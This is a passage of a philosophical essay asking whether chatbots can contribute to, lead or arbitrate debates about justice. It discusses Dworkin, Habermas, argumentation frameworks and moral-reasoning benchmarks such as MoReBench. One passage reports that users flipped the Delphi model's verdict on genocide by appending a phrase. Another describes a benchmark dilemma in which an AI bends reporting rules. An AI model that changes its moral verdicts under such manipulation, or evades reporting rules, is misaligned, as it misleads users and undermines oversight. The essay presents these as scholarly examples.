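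Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning system does harm that no person controlled or could have foreseen. Löhr argues that conversation with chatbots creates another such gap. Speakers are responsible to the particular people they address for the truth of what they say, but a person who seeks an explanation from a chatbot's side of the conversation finds nobody who owes her one. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or deny that they speak at all, and he prefers to extend it.

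He concludes too quickly that a company need not answer for a remark it could not predict. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But an airline sets its own fares, so it can say which statement about them is correct, whereas the developer of a chatbot that condemns bank searches on Monday and defends them on Tuesday cannot coherently stand behind both answers. The developer can reasonably answer for a policy, such as giving both sides of a contested question, because it chose the training that produces this behaviour. Daniel can hold the company to that policy, but he still has nobody to defend the claim about dignity.

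Ruth could take on the duty to defend the claim herself. If she reads the chatbot's argument, finds it convincing and repeats it as her own, she becomes committed to it and Daniel can challenge her. People do this all the time with arguments from books and friends. The chatbot has then contributed an argument, but Ruth is the participant. This fails only if she treats the chatbot as a speaker who can answer challenges for her. If Daniel presses her and she tells him to ask the chatbot, she has passed the duty to defend the claim to something that may say the opposite the next day.

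### Judging an argument without an author

One might reply that nobody needs to answer for an argument, because it is good or bad whoever produced it. Mallory borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which cracks in a rock happen to spell out a story that people could read and enjoy although nobody wrote it. Suppose the cracks instead spelled out this argument: a state violates people's dignity if it treats them as suspects merely because they are poor; searching only benefit claimants' accounts treats them as suspects merely because they are poor; so the searches violate their dignity. Daniel can see, without needing an author, that the conclusion follows and that the second premise is open to attack, since the office might say that it searches these accounts because their owners receive public money. If someone undecided finds the premises convincing, the argument gives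 her a reason to oppose the searches.

This seems right for arguments whose premises Ruth and Daniel can assess for themselves, but it fails for premises they have to take on trust. If the argument also cites a survey in which most claimants described such searches as humiliating, somebody has to vouch for the survey, and chatbots have invented sources before. It is also less helpful when a key word is unclear. If Daniel wants to know whether "dignity" here means equal standing among citizens or control over one's private life, he can ask a human author which she meant, and she is then committed to her answer. A chatbot's answer to the same question may fit the argument without reporting anything about how the argument was produced. He and Ruth can instead choose the reading that makes the argument strongest, as philosophers do with the fragments of dead authors.

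Doing without an author also creates a practical problem. People who must defend what they say have some reason to hold back their weaker arguments. A chatbot can produce forty arguments about bank searches in a minute without having to defend any of them, which leaves Ruth and Daniel to work out which ones are good.

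## Deciding whether a participant needs a stake or a moral standpoint

Even a chatbot that stood by everything it wrote would be an odd party to the neighbours' argument, because it pays no tax and has no savings for an office to search. Several philosophers conclude that machines are outsiders to debates about justice, however well they write. Some think a machine lacks a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from the outcome. Others think it lacks a standpoint, meaning a set of values from which someone can judge that an existing practice, or what most people say, is wrong. People can have either without the other. A baby has a stake in the tax but no view of it, whereas a retired judge in another country may have a considered view but no stake.

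### Fitting a practice and justifying it

A machine that learns from past practice may seem able to produce interpretations that fit a practice but not ones that also justify it, as Dworkin requires. Dworkin developed this requirement for judges in *Law's Empire* (1986), using the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a road accident injured her husband and children. She heard about it two hours later and went to the hospital, where she learned that one daughter had died, saw the state of the others and suffered severe shock. Courts had already awarded damages for shock to people at the scene of an accident. She sought damages too, though she had not been there.

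Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who writes down six possible principles and tests each against the earlier decisions. The principle that only physical injuries deserve compensation fails, because courts had compensated shock. Hercules also rejects a principle that allows compensation for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. The earlier decisions do not rule it out, but it gives no moral reason for the distinction. He then checks the surviving principles against a wider range of the community's laws and institutions. If several still fit, he chooses the one that shows the whole record in the best moral light. As Caputo explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), this last step combines the judge's own sense of abstract justice with the convictions of the community. When the two conflict, the judge must choose. Dworkin thought that majority opinion should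 usually prevail but should count for much less where serious constitutional rights are in question.

An argument for keeping machines out follows from this.

1. To interpret justice well, one must justify shared practices as well as fit them, and this can mean condemning part of what people now do.
2. A language model learns from a record of what people have said and done.
3. Patterns in that record can show which interpretations fit it, but not which of them is best.
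4. So a language model can supply fit but not justification.

Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that if software took over from judges entirely, it would keep repeating whatever view of people's lives the old rulings contained. She calls this danger "algorithmic conservatism". Courts that follow precedent are conservative too, but judges can find reasons to depart from it, they change their minds as they grow older, and new judges eventually replace them.

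The third premise is the weak point, because the record includes people's criticism of their own practices. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, argued that the Constitution tolerates no caste system. A program that learned to predict rulings from the majority opinions of the next fifty years would have learned to uphold segregation, but one that learned from everything people wrote in those years would also have learned Harlan's argument. From that argument it would have learned a general way to criticise a practice, which is to show that the practice breaks a principle its defenders claim to honour. A model can apply this method to new cases, as the chatbot did when it objected that the benefits office would treat poor claimants as a lower class of citizen.

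But a model that can reproduce Harlan's argument does not necessarily hold that he was right, and if it followed the most common view it would side with the majority. Caputo himself calls these models majoritarian, because the predominant view in their training text tends to shape their output. A model therefore needs something to pick out the dissent as the better argument, and on his account later training can do this. He compares a model's initial training on text to Dworkin's test of fit, and the later stage to justification. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, researchers write a list of principles, some taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and train the model to prefer the answers that best accord with them. Hercules chooses in much the same way among the interpretations that pass the test of fit. Caputo admits that the parallel is loose. Hercules rejects unprincipled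 readings while he is still testing for fit, whereas a model in its first stage of training takes in almost everything and applies no moral test.

Written principles also leave much open to interpretation. Caputo describes an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, who gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well and detected harmful answers better than a model trained on human ratings. But a model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training text, and would have to do the same with "just", so written principles bring Ruth and Daniel no closer to an answer.

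Caputo's remedy is to add cases, as courts do. A team at the University of Washington collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which changes in the facts would change the answer they wanted from an AI system, such as learning that many of the people affected were children. The team then used a language model to generate variants of each case and asked members of the public to judge the responses. The approach draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people often agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it. Ruth and Daniel may both think that the tax should not force a widow out of her house, Ruth because the widow needs it and Daniel because she and her husband earned it. Caputo suggests letting people choose principles and then decide cases to show what they mean by them. When he wrote, this was still a proposal because the team had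 not yet trained a model on its cases.

Later training can give a model something that works as a justification, but its developers chose the basis for it. A judge also owes much of her sense of justice to parents and teachers, but she can reject what they taught her. A chatbot will criticise its developers' principles if asked, but will normally still apply them in the next conversation.

If the argument worked, it would rule out a machine as arbiter and as a participant in any debate about reforming a practice. A machine would then also make a poor leader, because it would keep framing the question in familiar terms. It could still be a tool or a contributor, since it could set out the interpretations that fit and leave the justifying to Ruth. Given Caputo's reply, the argument mainly counts against a machine as arbiter. Somebody has to decide how far justice may override majority opinion,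 and the company that trained the model has largely decided that before anyone brings the case.

### Judgement that no rule captures

Another argument starts from how good moral judges seem to work. They can see that one search of a bank account is degrading and another is not, but they cannot write down a rule that would lead someone without their judgement to the same verdicts. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of morality. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* states it as the thesis that nobody can fully set out the relationship between moral and nonmoral properties. Suppose Ruth lists the features that make a search degrading, such as secrecy, lack of suspicion and the number of months it covers. Daniel can always add a fact that reverses the verdict, such as that the claimant asked for the search to clear her name.

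*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises how Purves and colleagues used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons, which would need programming that replicated human moral judgement. Their argument extends easily beyond weapons.

1. No set of rules captures good moral judgement.
2. A computer program is a set of rules.
3. So no computer program has good moral judgement.

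This argument is persuasive against programs that apply written rules. In 1984 the US Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which took away most of federal judges' discretion. Van Grunsven reports that the resulting grid of sentences was so mechanical that officials wrote a simple program to apply it. The grid provided no way to consider facts about a defendant that its designers had not thought of.

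The argument applies much less clearly to systems that learn from examples, because its premises use "rule" in different senses. In the first premise, a rule is a principle a person could state and follow, such as "never search without suspicion", while in the second it is any exact instruction to a machine. A language model does run on exact instructions, but they are instructions for multiplying very long lists of numbers, and nobody could read a moral code off them. The model acquired its responses from a vast number of examples, and Aristotelians, the main defenders of uncodifiability, think people acquire good judgement from examples too.

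A defender can reply that examples are not enough either. H. L. A. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone which details to copy, such as which hand his father used. Children usually get it right anyway, and Wittgenstein's followers explain this by a shared form of life, meaning the needs, reactions and activities that people have in common. A model has no such background and could go wrong in ways that no child would. This seems a fair worry about unfamiliar cases. In familiar ones, models have an advantage because their training text contains people's explanations of the examples as well as the examples themselves.

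Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, defend a stronger claim that does cover machine learning. They hold that practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) is by definition a power that nobody can turn into a program or a set of fixed responses to stimuli. They acknowledge that this requires a metaphysics in which some powers do not reduce to regular sequences of events. Someone who thinks that human brains work by regular physical processes must say either that people lack practical wisdom or that Groff and Symons have defined it wrongly. Their definition is also of little help to Daniel, who can examine the chatbot's argument about the tax but not whether such a power produced it.

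*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that every moral rule needs interpreting, and that agents show their character in how they interpret it. A machine that could interpret rules might express values we disapprove of, so nobody can program a perfectly moral agent in advance. This is a reason not to expect guarantees about machines, just as parents have none about their children. It does not show that a machine cannot interpret rules, since the problem arises only if it can.

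There is an older contrast between judgement and calculation. Hannah Arendt complained in 1971 that the officials who planned the Vietnam War had calculated when they should have judged, and Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, based a 1976 book on the distinction. Both were criticising people who had put figures on things that figures did not capture. Their complaint applies to anyone who asks a chatbot to score the tax for justice out of ten, but less obviously to a chatbot that writes out the considerations on each side, even though it produces that text by arithmetic.

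Van Grunsven's own argument is about perception more than rules. She draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, whose best-known example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law common and undignified, though she always treats her politely. In time she suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again and comes to see the young woman as spontaneous rather than undignified. Her view changes because she pays closer and fairer attention, not because the daughter-in-law has changed or because she has applied a new rule.

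Van Grunsven thinks moral progress consists partly in learning to see people in this way and continuing to do so. Non-autistic people have long misread the movements and expressions of autistic people as meaningless, but a parent can slowly learn what her autistic child's gestures mean. Van Grunsven thinks courts, at their best, help with this learning. A judge who has to look a defendant in the eye sometimes realises that a general rule does not suit the case. She argues that software, whether programmers wrote its rules or it learned from examples, works only on quantifiable data and so tends to leave out whatever is particular about a person.

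That description fits a sentencing grid or a risk score better than a language model, which can take in a claimant's own letter about her circumstances. The computer turns the letter into numbers, but a telephone can do the same to a voice, and callers still understand each other. The greater difficulty is that somebody has usually described the case before the model receives it. Murdoch's mother-in-law made moral progress by changing her description of her daughter-in-law. If an official types that a claimant "failed to disclose £9,000", and the money was what her late mother had put aside for a funeral, the official has made the moral mistake before the model responds. A human adjudicator working from the same file has the same problem, but she can ask to meet the claimant.

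Van Grunsven concedes that seeing people in person does not guarantee fairness. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, yet employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in its first ten years. She replies that machines would not cure this, and that campaigners got the law changed by making people look at them, as when disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol in 1990. Her point about protest is strong, but the court figures suggest that judges sometimes need help noticing what they overlook, and a machine could help by prompting them to consider adjustments.

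The arguments from judgement and perception therefore count most strongly against a machine as arbiter in a particular person's case, and somewhat against it as a participant in a dispute about that person. They also favour a human discussion leader, who may notice that someone at the table has gone quiet. They don't count against a machine as a tool or contributor, and they hardly affect the general argument about the tax, which Ruth and Daniel conduct almost entirely in words.

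### Living under the outcome

Some philosophers would object to even a machine with excellent judgement taking part, because they think a debate about justice belongs to the people who will have to live with the result. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and does not much mind whether a doctor or a machine made it. But if a robot judge sentenced a defendant, even with less bias than a human judge, he thinks we would lose the reciprocity between fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. A human judge is subject to the same laws as the defendant and can be called to account under them. Similarly, he thinks citizens' participation in politics may lead to better decisions, but also affirms their standing as free and equal members of the community.

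The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his theory of morality, discourse ethics, on this kind of exchange. Its main principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned does or could approve of it as a participant in a practical discussion. The discussion has to take place between people rather than in one person's head, because people's interests depend partly on how they describe them, and others must be free to criticise those descriptions. Daniel may say that the tax threatens his independence, but he has to talk to Ruth to find out whether she accepts "independence" as the right word for a second holiday.

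Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies the theory to chatbots. According to Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms she shares with her hearers, and that she is sincere. If Ruth says that the searches humiliate claimants, she can support the first claim from her experience of the world and the second from her relations with other people. Her conduct will show in time whether she was sincere. A chatbot's sentences appear to make the same claims, but Monti argues that it has no experience, place in a community or inner life with which to support them. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform in language without being agents in it. They also cannot revise their own guidelines. If the developers ban a word, the chatbot cannot contest the ban and get the norm changed. And even if the chatbot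 persuades Ruth, she cannot persuade it in return, whatever its text says.

Set out briefly, the argument is this.

1. Only a discussion among those who must live under a norm, and who can answer one another as equals, can show that the norm is valid.
2. A machine does not live under the norm and cannot answer anyone as an equal.
3. So a machine has no place in that discussion.

The argument that a participant needs a stake confuses having a stake with being able to answer, and the requirement is hard to defend. Barristers argue for clients whose fate they will not share, and foreigners sometimes see a country's injustices more clearly than its citizens do. In the late 1930s the Carnegie Corporation deliberately looked abroad for someone to study the position of black Americans, and chose the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. His book *An American Dilemma* (1944) argued that white Americans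 were betraying their own ideals of equality, and the Supreme Court cited the book ten years later when it ruled against segregated schools. Myrdal did not have to live under American segregation, but few people would say that this disqualified his argument. People often treat a stake as a reason for suspicion, which is why nobody may judge their own case.

Myrdal was only partly an outsider, though. He had lived under a country's laws, he knew what it was to be slighted, and he could reply to his American critics. So his example shows that a contributor needs no stake in the particular outcome, but not that something to which nothing has ever mattered can understand what justice is for. Monti simply asserts that chatbots have no inner states, so a reader who is unsure about that will be less sure of his conclusion. But even if he is right, his argument concerns whose agreement makes a norm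 valid, not where the reasons come from. If a chatbot suggests a reason and everyone concerned accepts it after debating it, the people whose agreement counts have met the requirement.

Advocates also differ from chatbots in that we usually know whom they represent. A chatbot gains nothing if a tax on high incomes is defeated, but the executives of the company that built it may gain a lot. Monti worries about this kind of influence. He sees a risk of domination because whoever controls a widely used chatbot can affect the words its users choose when they interpret their own needs. His point about guidelines is weaker, since a diplomat can't rewrite her instructions either and may still make a good argument, although she, unlike a chatbot, can resign over them.

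Discourse ethics excludes a machine from being a participant of the kind Habermas had in mind. It also excludes a machine as arbiter, even one whose verdicts are correct, because people have to reach the agreement themselves. It still allows a machine to serve as a tool or a contributor. A machine that leads the discussion is a borderline case. We often want a mediator with no stake in the outcome, but a mediator who also supplied the vocabulary in which both sides described their interests would be doing much of the discussing for them.

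### Questions that more data cannot settle

According to a survey that Tasioulas cites, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that this would be a mistake however good the technology became, because it could not happen without a loss in the quality of decisions. He holds that politics in the strict sense begins when people have collected the available facts and consulted the experts, and it is still unclear what to do. Algorithms, he argues, need clear categories and well-defined problems, and cannot assess whether the problem itself makes sense. He concludes that they are unsuited to politics in this strict sense.

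The second premise rests on an outdated picture of machines. In an article submitted in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Innerarity describes artificial intelligence as a matter of "if… then" decision trees and binary logic, which ignores context and cannot cope with ambiguity. A chatbot asked whether the tax is just will usually distinguish several senses of "just", and may point out a doubtful assumption in the question. All digital computers work with zeros and ones, but this does not restrict them to yes-or-no answers, since binary code can also represent ambiguous text. Innerarity adds that a child can recognise cats after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. Language models do need enormous amounts of text for their initial training, but Caputo notes that they can then often pick up a new task from a few examples. None of this proves that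 language models handle ambiguity well, but the claim that machines cannot do so needs testing, because it does not follow from the nature of computers.

The first premise is better, and most of the argument's value depends on it alone. If the facts do not settle whether the tax is just, a machine with all the facts has not settled it either. Dworkin would add that something other than facts can settle a question. People who are still uncertain once they have the data may need better arguments, which a machine might help to find. Innerarity's claim that "democracy exists because of not knowing" is therefore compatible with considerable progress on questions about justice.

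Sometimes better arguments will not settle the question either. Tasioulas thinks that values are often incommensurable, so there may be several reasonable options and no single best one. Someone may see that teaching would suit her better than surgery, even though no one profession is best for her all things considered. In public decisions too, two judges may disagree about whether to grant bail to a man who looks after his elderly father, because one gives more weight to the gravity of the charge and the other to the father. Reformers who want to remove "noise", or unwanted variation, from such decisions tend to treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that some of the variation may be reasonable disagreement about how to weigh different values.

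Tasioulas and Innerarity both argue that when several options are equally reasonable, it matters who has the right to choose, even if a machine would choose no worse than people and do it faster. For Tasioulas, people express and develop their characters by choosing among reasonable alternatives, and they lose a valuable kind of autonomy if a machine chooses for them. He allows that consistency also matters, particularly in sentencing, and that the balance may differ between kinds of decision. For Innerarity, a democratic decision is legitimate because people authorised it, not because it is the best one available.

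This argument only rules out giving a machine the final decision, and it would equally rule out giving that decision to a committee of philosophers. It gives no reason to stop a machine from arguing for the tax the day before the vote, as long as Ruth and Daniel cast the votes. They would still need to know whether its arguments were good.

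## Testing the arguments a machine contributes

Suppose a council wants to fill the places at a popular school by lottery. Ruth calls this fair, Daniel calls it unfair, and a chatbot offers each of them arguments. They need a way to tell its good arguments from its bad ones that doesn't depend on knowing the right conclusion, because that is what they disagree about.

### Programs that argue from past cases

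Researchers wrote programs that produced arguments about disputed terms long before chatbots. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley, an American lawyer and computer scientist, built HYPO, which produced arguments about trade secrets. A company that accuses a rival of stealing a secret has to show that the information was secret, and courts have no exact test for that. Ashley described each past case by features he called dimensions, such as how many outsiders the company had told and what it had done to protect the information.

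Given a new dispute, HYPO built an argument in three steps. For one side, it cited a past win that shared as many relevant dimensions as possible with the new case. For the other side, it listed differences between the two cases and cited a counterexample, a similar case that had gone the other way. It then replied for the first side by showing how the counterexample differed from the new case. It could also suggest hypothetical changes to the facts that would strengthen or weaken a side's position. A similar program for the council might give Ruth the example of garden plots, which the council already allots by lottery, and give Daniel the example of music lessons, where the council dropped a lottery after parents complained.

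HYPO gave no verdict on who should win. Its users could check every step, because each citation led to a real case and each comparison to a listed feature. But Ashley had chosen the features, and a lawyer who thought he had left out something important could raise that with him but not with the program.

### Arguments that appeal to different values

Past cases don't help much when people agree about the cases but disagree about which values matter most. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments survive a debate, given only a list of the arguments and which ones attack which. In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon, a British computer scientist, added values to Dung's method, so that one argument could defeat another for one audience but not for a different one.

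A value-based argumentation framework consists of arguments, the attacks between them, a set of values, and an assignment of one value to each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values, without ties. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed. To find which arguments are acceptable to an audience, one accepts every argument that faces no successful attack, rejects every argument that those successfully attack, and repeats this with the rest.

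The dispute about the school has three arguments.

- **A** (value: equal chance). The lottery is fair because every applicant has the same chance.
- **B** (value: desert). The lottery is unfair because it ignores effort. B attacks A.
- **C** (value: opportunity). Selecting for effort would be unfair, because measured effort tracks parental income. C attacks B.

Daniel ranks desert first. For him, C's attack on B fails because he ranks B's value above C's. B's attack on A succeeds, so he accepts B and C and rejects A. He can grant C's point that measured effort tracks income without thinking that this outweighs desert. Ruth ranks opportunity above desert, so for her C's attack on B succeeds and she rejects B. No remaining argument attacks A, so she accepts A and C regardless of where she ranks equal chance.

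| Audience's ranking | C's attack on B | B's attack on A | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert first | Fails | Succeeds | B and C |
| Equal chance, then desert, then opportunity | Fails | Fails | A, B and C |
| Opportunity above desert | Succeeds | Does not matter, since B is out | A and C |

Someone with the middle ranking accepts all three arguments. She agrees that the lottery ignores effort, and regrets it, but does not think this is enough to make the lottery unfair.

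Arguments can also attack one another in a circle, but this is a problem only if they all have the same value. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as its target's. If the values differ, at least one argument in the circle must attack an argument with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails.

The program shows that the neighbours disagree only because they rank desert and opportunity differently, so they don't need to argue about equal chances. It also shows what effect a new argument would have. Bench-Capon assigned factual claims the value of truth, which every audience ranks first. If a study found that measured effort does not track parental income in this city, it would therefore defeat C for everybody. Ruth would then have to accept B, and could keep A only if she ranked equal chance above desert.

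It leaves people to supply the arguments, decide which of them conflict, choose a value for each and rank the values. The choice of values can change the outcome. Suppose Ruth says that C is really about desert, because children do not deserve credit for effort that their parents' money made possible. C and B then have the same value, so C's attack succeeds for every audience and even Daniel must accept the lottery, although only C's label has changed. Whether C is an argument about desert depends on what desert is, which is the kind of question the neighbours wanted help with.

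### Programs that learned verdicts

Other early systems, such as MedEthEx, gave verdicts. A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that fitted all her answers and used it to predict her answers to new cases. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out, the program needed one definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Bench-Capon's method treats such trainers as two separate audiences.

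In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them from paid workers online. Users typed in an action and received a short verdict, such as "It's wrong." They soon found that they could reverse a verdict by adding a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy", even when the action was genocide. Delphi also gave no reasons for its verdicts, so Ruth and Daniel would have had no argument to examine.

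In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) suggest a different use for such models. If a model like Delphi rates helping a friend to spread fake news as acceptable, developers would normally correct this as a mistake. Pock and his co-authors propose that we might instead read it as evidence of how some part of society thinks. They hold that a model trained on enough representative text already has the concept of fairness, with all the contradictions people have put into it, and that a model without later moral training might therefore help philosophers more. That may be so, but a philosopher who learns that many people tolerate fake news among friends still has to work out whether they should.

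The same limit applies to using language models in conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that tries to find and fix defects in our words. Haket and Daniels thought that conceptual engineers underestimate how much people's use of these words varies. For *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024), they took 24 words, including "duty", "truth" and "family", from recordings of 1,251 British conversations. They used BERT, an older language model, to compute a vector for each occurrence of a word from the surrounding text, then grouped similar vectors.

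"Duty" had the most varied uses of the 24 words. Its uses fell into five groups that overlapped considerably, and the main direction of variation accounted for only 6 per cent of the differences between them. A philosopher who proposed a single improved meaning for "duty" would therefore miss many of the ways people use the word. Haket and Daniels concluded that each word needs its own treatment and that improving words on a large scale may not be feasible. Their map can help someone see which conversations a new definition would disrupt, but it gives no reason to prefer that definition. A chatbot could draft a definition of "fair" and offer reasons for adopting it, but those reasons would need testing like any others.

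### Asking readers which answer is better

The simplest test is to show people a chatbot's moral reasoning and ask what they think of it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate explanations of why certain actions were wrong or acceptable, without telling them that GPT-4 had written half of them. GPT-4's explanations did better on almost every measure. But undergraduates wrote the other half, and there were only ten pairs of explanations.

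Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. In the draft described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told *Scientific American* that such results should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

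The word "perceived" in the study's title matters because readers who have not settled a dilemma themselves cannot easily tell whether advice about it is correct, and may go by its tone and polish. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to style. Training on human ratings also gives chatbots an advantage in any such comparison, and some readers may rate Appiah lower for telling them what they would rather not hear. The ratings show that ordinary readers found GPT-4o's reasons at least as good as a distinguished philosopher's, which is more than most people would have predicted a few years earlier, but they don't establish that the reasons were as good.

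Instead of asking people what they think of a model's advice, one could check whether its judgements match their own, but the result depends heavily on how one measures a match. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets correlated closely but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. Ratings can correlate closely and still be wrong, just as the readings of a thermometer that is always five degrees too high correlate perfectly with the temperature. Even from a perfect match, Ruth and Daniel would learn only what most people think of lotteries, which they could have learned from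 a poll.

### Marking the reasoning

Philosophy teachers regularly give the same mark to two students who reach opposite conclusions. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to mark language models the same way. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone asks whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked as a gesture of care. In another, an AI system doing research could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

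Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, and the schemes have 23,018 in total. The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3, for something critically important to a good answer, to −3, for something critically damaging. A second expert reviewed each scheme. A language model then decided whether the tested model's reasoning met each criterion. Chiu and colleagues mostly marked the reasoning that models write out before they answer, or a summary of it where the developer keeps the full text private.

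Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and 53 per cent of those about identifying the relevant considerations. They did worst at explaining how to weigh the considerations against each other, averaging 48 per cent (calculated from the models' individual scores; the paper's text gives 41.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 27 per cent on this part, although it was among the best models of its time at mathematics and programming. The researchers found no clear relation between scores for moral reasoning and scores for mathematics or code.

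To check whether the marking schemes favoured particular conclusions, the researchers asked one group of experts to write good arguments about 30 of the dilemmas and another group to write good arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that markers can grade an argument without first agreeing on the answer. Since even experts who were trying to write good arguments scored far below 1, a middling score does not show that a model reasons worse than a philosopher. The experts' essays were only about 500 words long, though, which limited how many criteria they could meet.

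A further 150 cases tested whether models could reason within a given moral theory. The models averaged 66 per cent for Kant's ethics of duty and 65 for utilitarianism, but only 58 for Aristotle's ethics of virtue and 57 for contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. So someone who asks a model for the Aristotelian case against the lottery may get a weaker argument than someone who asks for the utilitarian case, and may wrongly attribute the weakness to Aristotle's theory.

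In *Learning When Not to Measure*, Rathje (2024) raised a related worry about dignity. Fair distribution requires comparing people, such as by checking who has less, but Kant held that a person's worth is beyond comparison. Rathje suggested that training a model to distribute things fairly might lead it to weigh people against each other when it should not. This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test with pairs of cases, one about allocating school places and the other about sacrificing a pupil's interests for the good of the rest.

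### Marking the marking scheme

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought that *MoReBench* had made the models look worse than they were. They reasoned that the philosophers' marking schemes listed everything a good answer might include, while the models had only been asked to answer a question, which a sensible answer does without mentioning everything. So they had the models write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. The schemes by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' schemes. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68 and 72 per cent.

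This is good evidence that the models can find the considerations that philosophers think relevant. But four much smaller and older models covered between 81 and 86 per cent, about as much as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge, but the task may be too easy to separate good reasoners from poor ones. Almost any dilemma involves honesty, harm, consent and the interests of third parties, so a list that mentions them all will match a good part of most schemes.

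Zhu and Lazar also looked for considerations that only one side raised, in 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' schemes seemed to have the most to add. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, for example that an answer should present both sides or connect its reasoning to its conclusion. They accept that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations. The two sides were about even on consequences. The models raised respect for dignity 50 times where the philosophers had not, and the reverse happened 4 times. The philosophers more often added general duties and effects specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career.

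Finally, Zhu and Lazar found that scores depended partly on how the criteria were worded. Under the instructions for *MoReBench*, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the philosophers' criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar marked the old answers again under the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

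Part of this increase seems deserved, because some of the original criteria combined two demands, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane, and an answer could fail by meeting only one. But it is awkward that language models rewrote an exam that language models then take, and criteria that more answers can meet will produce higher scores. The revised exam also hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It is more likely that the exam no longer measures the difference between them than that they are equally good at moral reasoning.

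Zhu and Lazar acknowledge two further gaps. No people took the exam alongside the models, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The marking also does not test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists. The second gap is more serious for Ruth and Daniel, because a list of everything relevant to school admissions is only the start of an argument about the lottery.

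### Applying a theory to an unfamiliar world

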